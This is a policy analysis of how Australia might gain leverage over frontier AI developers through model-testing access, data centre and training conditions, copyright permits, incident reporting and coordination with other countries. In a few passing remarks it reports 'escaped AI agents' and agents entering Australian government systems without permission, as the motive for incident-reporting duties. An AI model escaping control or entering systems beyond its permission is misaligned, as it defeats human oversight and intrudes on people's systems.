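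Britain's own access to new models is less secure than its reputation suggests. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until the American government had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links the request to three models the companies launched on 22 September: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

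The US soon dropped the request, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 12 October 2026). But the episode showed that the world's best-funded government testers could lose early access at Washington's request. If Australia had been relying on British results, it would have had none for Mythos 5.1 before the model's release.

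## What bargaining power Australia has

Britain's testers could lose early access to new models because the developers and the American government controlled that access. Australia also controls some things that developers want, including customers, government contracts, sites with electricity and permission to copy creative work for training. What Australia can ask for in return depends on how much a developer wants each of these and whether the developer could get it elsewhere.

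### Customers and government contracts

Frontier developers do not usually publish their Australian revenue, but it can be roughly estimated from Australia's share of the world's economic output, which is about 1.5%. If the developer with US$20 billion in revenue earned that share of it in Australia, its Australian revenue would be US$300 million, or about A$430 million. The real share could be higher, since so many Australian workers use AI regularly. A developer would probably not redesign a model to keep 1.5% or even 3% of its revenue, but it might well agree to report incidents or appoint a local representative.

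Australian governments also have bargaining power as customers. The public sector employs about 2.5 million people across all levels of government. If a fifth of them had AI subscriptions costing A$500 a year each, governments would spend A$250 million a year, split among several suppliers. A standard contract could require each supplier to report within 72 hours of discovering that one of its agents had entered an Australian government system, even if the agent was still in training. Governments could do this without an Act of Parliament.

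The threat to buy elsewhere is believable for office software, which many companies sell. It is much weaker for cyber defence, because agencies badly need the best models. Abigail Bradshaw, head of the Australian Signals Directorate, told the parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are "several leagues ahead" of competitors. According to Information Age's *'Matter of urgency': Govt wants frontier AI training in Australia* (2026), she also said that her agency's access to the best models relies entirely on a digital connection with the United States. Chris Crozier, the Department of Defence's chief AI officer, did not want to depend on offshore technology "where someone can have a bad day and turn it off".

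### Sites and power for data centres

Albanese argues that Australia has leverage mainly because AI needs land and energy. *Australia Just Set the Terms for AI* (Furze, 2026) quotes him as saying in July that because of this need, "we can set the terms". He added that Australia had to do so before companies built whatever they wanted.

The first attempt was the Australian Government's *Expectations of data centres and AI infrastructure developers* (2026), published in March. It asks developers of large data centres to:

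- serve the national interest, including by protecting sensitive data and limiting who can enter or connect to a site
- add enough clean energy or storage to offset their demand, and pay their share of transmission costs
- use little water, and drinking water only where they must
- train local workers and create secure jobs
- give Australian start-ups and researchers computing power on favourable terms

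Commonwealth regulators give priority to the proposals that come closest to meeting these expectations. A company that ignores the expectations breaks no law, but its application may wait longer. HWL Ebsworth's *Australia’s new AI data centre expectations come with a green price tag* also says that they affect priority but are not legally binding. None of the five expectations covers testing a model or reporting what it does.

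Faster federal approval has some value to companies, but electricity supply is the main bottleneck. Mallesons' *AI data centres in Australia* calls a grid connection "the ticket to play" and criticises the government for presenting its expectations as demands without saying how it would remove obstacles. The Commonwealth does not control grid connections alone, so it has to work with states and energy market bodies. Some states also want the investment more than strict conditions. Queensland, for example, resisted the renewable power rule.

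Australia has more than 250 data centres and ranked second in the world as a destination for data centre investment in 2024, according to the United States Studies Centre's *By the numbers*. Pinsent Masons' *Australian government unveils prioritised support for ‘national interest’ data centres* cites a forecast of A$85 billion to A$135 billion in investment within a decade.

The Strategist's *Data centres are Australia’s chance to shape AI’s future* (2026) reports that leading American technology companies were expected to spend about A$940 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. Australia's forecast investment of about A$8.5 billion to A$13.5 billion a year is only around 1% of that. The article argues that data centres would give Australia a voice in how AI develops, but concedes that "Australia needs AI companies more than AI companies need Australia".

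A developer would also lose less by building elsewhere than the cost of a data centre suggests. If a site in Queensland would save a company A$500 million compared with the best site in Canada, the company would lose A$500 million by going to Canada, however many billions it had planned to spend in Queensland. Australia's sunshine, land and political stability make its sites better, but every new condition Australia imposes reduces that advantage.

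Once a data centre is running, the government may have more power over its owner, who cannot move the building. The economist Raymond Vernon described this shift in 1971 as the "obsolescing bargain". The frontier developer may only be a tenant, though, which would limit the government's power over it. Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) reports that Anthropic will lease part of a A$32 billion hub that a Singaporean company, Zerra DC, has proposed in Queensland. Zerra would own the building, and Anthropic could leave when its lease allowed. The local council had not yet approved the hub when the article appeared in September.

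### Conditions on training in Australia

The government went further in September with a consultation on mandatory standards. International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026) says the proposals cover data centres of at least 30 megawatts and companies that train AI on a large scale in Australia. Those companies would have to meet minimum safety and security requirements and tell the government about defined "reportable AI incidents".

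The parliamentary committee proposed more conditions, including early access to new models for security agencies. Bradshaw had suggested something similar at a hearing in September. At the time, her agency was learning about escaped AI agents mostly from the media and voluntary conversations, Information Age reports. The committee's final report also recommended reserving computing capacity for domestic use, according to Telecompaper, and penalising companies that do not pay creators for training data, according to Dynamic Business.

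Each of these conditions is reasonable, but Australia is asking for all of them in return for much the same permission. A developer deciding between Queensland and Canada will add up the cost of the power, water, reserved computing, payments to artists and early access. If the total is too high, the government will have to drop a condition. Early access probably costs the developer little compared with building a wind farm, so the government should not drop it first merely because it has fewer supporters than the conditions that benefit artists or farmers.

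Conditions on training currently give Australia little power over frontier models because their developers train them elsewhere. Unless copyright law changes, Anthropic is expected to use the Queensland hub for *inference* (running finished models).

### Copyright as something to trade

Training AI involves copying huge amounts of text, images and music. FB Rice's *Training AI in Australia* explains that infringement under Australian copyright law depends on acts done in Australia. Copying a Brisbane author's novel into a training dataset without permission could therefore be unlawful if done in Queensland, while American law would govern the same copying in California. According to Pinsent Masons, Australia has neither the broad American defence of "fair use" nor an exception for text and data mining, which would let companies copy works to analyse them.

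*Australia AI copyright fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in July that AI companies were offering tens of billions of dollars in data centre investment in exchange for a copyright exception, which the government had ruled out the year before. In September an OpenAI vice-president, Ann O'Leary, said the company was not ready to discuss training models in Australia unless negotiations could get past "the gating problem of the copyright barriers".

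The same week, Senator Pocock tabled confidential consultation papers showing two options the government was considering. In the first, a developer could train on any unprotected Australian material once it had made deals with enough rights holders. In the second, it would make deals with industry bodies, which could also license non-members' work. Under either option, creators who wanted to opt out would have to protect their work digitally. The shadow attorney-general, Michaelia Cash, called this a text and data mining exception "with an opt-out bolted on". The government said it was still consulting and wanted creators to have control and payment.

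Dean Ormston, who heads the music licensing body APRA AMCOS, offered to negotiate a price. The Strategist's article on data centres argues that the real obstacle is legal risk in the United States, not price. A company that paid for an Australian licence would accept that a market for training data exists, and rights holders could use that against its fair use defence in American courts. On this account, even a cheap licence could be very expensive for OpenAI. That would explain why OpenAI will not pay, though the argument would also suit a company that wanted to avoid paying for other reasons.

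Good Ancestors proposes getting around the problem with a training permit, which its chief executive describes in The Strategist's *Compensating creators while unlocking AI training in Australia* (2026). The developer would pay the government a fee, let Australian creators opt out, and meet the data centre expectations and other conditions in the national interest. In return, it would have legal certainty that copyright did not restrict its training. A separate public fund would pay creators, much as an existing scheme pays authors whose books are in public libraries.

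A permit has a big safety advantage over an exception written into the Copyright Act, because the government could attach safety conditions to the permit and suspend it if a developer broke them. Parliament would find it politically hard to repeal an exception after companies had invested billions. But with a permit, creators would lose the right to refuse a price and negotiate a better one. Pocock thinks the government should change nothing without the consent of most rights holders, and CPA quotes him warning against Australia becoming "the copyright equivalent of the Cayman Islands".

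Keeping the current law also has drawbacks for creators, because developers can keep using Australian work to train models overseas. Australia can refuse permission for local training, but creators may still not be paid.

### Would local training bring influence?

Arabia argues that the AI safety regulator can be effective only if Australia joins the frontier supply chain. According to So, she wants to "attract training compute to Australia" and sees copyright licensing arrangements as the first and main barrier. A developer that trained models in Queensland would be easier to regulate, because an inspector could visit, a court could make orders about the computers, and the company would have staff and money at stake in Australia.

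The review of the Medicare incident similarly advised attracting developers' research and safety work to gain leverage. PM&C also recommended working with OpenAI's Australian Taskforce and exploring staff exchanges with developers. These exchanges could start without a new data centre, and might teach officials more about a developer's safety work than hosting one would.

Cameron Gifford, a deputy secretary at PM&C, told the inquiry that local training would bring "access and influence", including easier discussions between police and AI companies about threats to life. Helen Wilson of the industry department said Australians working in Silicon Valley had already come home to join the AI Safety Institute, and thought local training would attract more.

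Australia has some leverage even over companies that build their products elsewhere. X paid a penalty over its answers to eSafety, and Valve had to obey Australian consumer law. Local investment also doesn't guarantee access. Britain is home to Google DeepMind and to offices of OpenAI and Anthropic, but the US government could still interrupt Britain's testing.

Others worry that courting developers will weaken regulation. Pocock called the major parties' promises of leverage "unrealistic". Darcie Newland of the Working with Women Alliance wrote in The Point that policymakers ask what Australia must do to attract AI companies' investment "instead of asking how their products will be made safe". She pointed out that the government treats technology companies as untrustworthy when it discusses online safety but as partners when it discusses AI and national security.

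Ireland's experience gives her view some support. Many American technology companies have their European headquarters there, so the Irish privacy regulator leads many European cases against them. In December 2020 it proposed fining WhatsApp €30 million to €50 million for not telling people enough about how it used their data. Regulators from other European countries objected, and the final fine, in September 2021, was €225 million. Ireland has since imposed much larger fines, including €1.2 billion on Meta in 2023, so a country that hosts these companies can still enforce the law strictly. But the WhatsApp case suggests that outside checks on the host country's regulator help.

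Australia has no such outside check, and the Office of AI is responsible for both the new standards and attracting AI training. PM&C's *Getting it right* (2026), the September consultation paper, says "we cannot afford to forgo data centre investment". That may be true, but publishing it during a negotiation could weaken Australia's position. Keeping the safety regulator separate from the Office of AI would at least prevent the officials seeking a deal from also deciding whether to fine the company.

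### What companies did when they disliked a rule

At the October hearings, Google warned that AI rules unique to Australia could isolate the country from international standards, raise exporters' costs and delay access to new technology. Google and Microsoft also argued that over-regulation could make Australia unattractive to investors, according to The Queenslander's *AI giants fly in as safety, copyright debates heat up* (2026). Both arguments imply that a developer might offer Australians less, though neither is a threat to leave.

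**Facebook's news block** is the best-known Australian case. In February 2021 Parliament was about to pass a law that could make Facebook and Google pay news publishers, with an arbitrator setting the price if talks failed. In response, Facebook stopped Australians from viewing or sharing news on its platform. It also blocked pages run by health departments, charities and the Bureau of Meteorology.

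Within a week the government agreed to amendments, including one that required the minister to consider a company's existing deals with publishers before applying the law to it. Facebook then restored the news, and both companies made deals with publishers. The head of the ACCC at the time later valued these at more than A$200 million a year in total. The minister never applied the law to either company, and in 2024 Facebook's owner, Meta, said it would not renew its deals.

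Google had threatened to withdraw its search engine over the same law but did not. The companies probably acted differently because Facebook could remove news and keep most of its Australian advertising, while Google could not remove search without losing much of its Australian business. An AI developer could copy Facebook by withholding its newest model while still selling the old one.

**The under-16 social media law** took effect on 10 December 2025, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million for platforms that do not take reasonable steps to keep children from having accounts. It initially covered ten big platforms, including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. By mid-January, the government reported that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. The platforms objected, and Reddit challenged the law in the High Court, but all ten kept operating in Australia. They did so despite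 having good reason to fear that other countries would copy the law, which several countries were already planning to do.

In **Europe**, companies have mostly delayed AI products rather than withheld them. Google released its chatbot Bard in the European Union in July 2023, about two months after opening it in 180 countries and territories. Meta paused the launch of its AI assistant there in June 2024 and released a limited version in March 2025. Apple held back most of its AI features there until April 2025. Privacy and competition law caused much of the delay, rather than the EU's AI Act, and companies may blame a law for a delay they wanted anyway.

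The EU has about 16 times Australia's population, so a developer would give up much less by making Australians wait than by making Europeans wait. Delay is therefore a more realistic threat than permanent withdrawal. A delay would matter little for a video generator, but more for a model that helps banks and power companies find security weaknesses before attackers do.

How companies respond also depends on what the rule requires. In its submission to the inquiry, Anthropic sought copyright exemptions but also asked governments, including Australia's, to impose safety obligations on AI companies. It would look odd if Anthropic then left Australia because it had to publish a safety framework.

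### A simple model of whether a developer stays

Suppose a developer makes an annual profit *M* in Australia, which it would lose by leaving. Complying with a new Australian rule costs *C* a year. There is a probability *p* that other countries copy the rule, which would cost the developer *L* a year. The developer stays if

*M > C + pL*

Suppose, for illustration, that *M* is A$200 million, a little under half of the A$430 million in revenue estimated above. If *C* is A$15 million, *p* is 0.2 and *L* is A$2 billion, the right-hand side is A$15 million plus A$400 million, or A$415 million. This is more than *M*, so the developer leaves.

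Compliance in Australia accounts for only A$15 million of that. The rest comes from the fear of setting a precedent, and the developer would leave if the chance of the rule being copied elsewhere were above about 9%. OpenAI's position on copyright looks similar, if it is true that an Australian licence could weaken its defence in American courts.

| Approach | *M* | *C* | *p* | *L* | *C + pL* | Result |
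| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Australia alone adopts a demanding new rule | A$200m | A$15m | 0.2 | A$2bn | A$415m | Leaves |
| Australia copies duties the developer already meets elsewhere | A$200m | Near zero | Near zero | Any | Near zero | Stays |
| Australia copies those duties and adds fast incident reports | A$200m | A$3m | 0.5 | A$20m | A$13m | Stays |
| Australia adopts the demanding rule with several other countries | A$1.5bn | A$25m | 0.3 | A$2bn | A$625m | Stays |

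The third row shows that Australia can sometimes regulate before other countries do. Other countries are quite likely to copy a rule on incident reports, but the developer would lose little if they did. The fourth row assumes that the group brings the developer A$1.5 billion in annual profit and that compliance costs rise only a little, because one set of tests and documents serves every member. The developer stays even though the chance of further copying is higher than in the first row.

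The model probably overstates the benefit of leaving, because it counts the whole cost of other countries copying the rule, and leaving Australia would not necessarily stop them. Suppose leaving only reduced the chance of copying from 20% to 15%. The developer would then avoid an expected loss of A$100 million, plus A$15 million in compliance costs. That is less than its A$200 million profit, so it should stay. This may be why the social media companies accepted the under-16 law. Leaving Australia could not have stopped an idea that was already popular overseas.

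The model also leaves out delay, the third choice that companies made in Europe. A developer that withheld a new AI model for six months might lose only a small part of *M* while it waited for the government to change the rule. The model also assumes that all developers earn the same profit. A small foreign laboratory with A$1 million in Australian profit would leave over compliance costs alone.

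### Pressure from Washington

A developer may not need to leave Australia if its own government will argue on its behalf. In February 2025, President Trump signed a memorandum proposing tariffs in response to foreign taxes, fines and regulations that target American technology companies. That June, he broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, and Canada dropped the tax within days. In August, he threatened to impose more tariffs on countries that kept digital taxes or rules, and to limit exports of American chips to them.

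US limits on chips would particularly damage Australia's plans, because the data centres it hopes to use as leverage need those chips. Australia's free trade agreement with the United States offers only some protection, since the United States still put a 10% tariff on most Australian goods in April 2025.

American politicians have also targeted Australian regulation directly. In November 2025 Jim Jordan, chair of the House Judiciary Committee, asked the eSafety Commissioner to give evidence about how her work affects Americans' speech. Australia went ahead with the under-16 law the next month, so such pressure does not always work. But the government might give way more readily on a rule with less public support.

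Because most frontier developers are American, a law on frontier models will apply mainly to American companies, even if its wording is neutral. Copying California's or New York's duties would help Australia answer American objections, since it could say it was asking for little more than American states already do. This argument would have limited force with the Trump administration, which has opposed state AI laws too. Early access for Australian security agencies would be more sensitive than a published safety framework. Given Britain's experience, Australia would be wise to discuss such access with Washington before making it a condition.

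### Acting with other countries

The Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry accepts that the government should set standards but wants them to be aligned internationally. Copying foreign rules is the quickest way to do that and gives developers little reason to leave, but it limits Australia to what other governments have already required. For example, no foreign law makes a developer tell Services Australia that an AI agent has entered its website.

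Australia could get more by acting with other countries. On 30 November 2026 the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always stay in control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Australia is a G20 member and is already planning duties on two of these, incident reporting and independent evaluation.

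In the model, a compact would help only if it led to binding rules in countries with enough customers. The G20 normally works by consensus, so the United States and China could each weaken the text or block it. Britain itself may not be ready to bind developers. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of legal powers to examine models among the gaps in British law.

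A smaller group of countries might achieve more, and sooner. Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea could agree to use the same form and deadline for incident reports, and to share the reports they receive. A developer could then report to all five governments with little more work than reporting to one. It would also find it much harder to withhold a model from all five markets than from Australia alone. The members would still have to settle which of them tests a model first, and what they would do if the US government objected.

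Waiting for a compact would be risky for Australia, because its bill is due in early 2027 and the G20 leaders may not meet until late that year. Parliament could impose the duties that developers already meet elsewhere, require fast incident reports, and let the regulator recognise a joint standard later. Australia would then have working rules to offer the other countries in negotiations.
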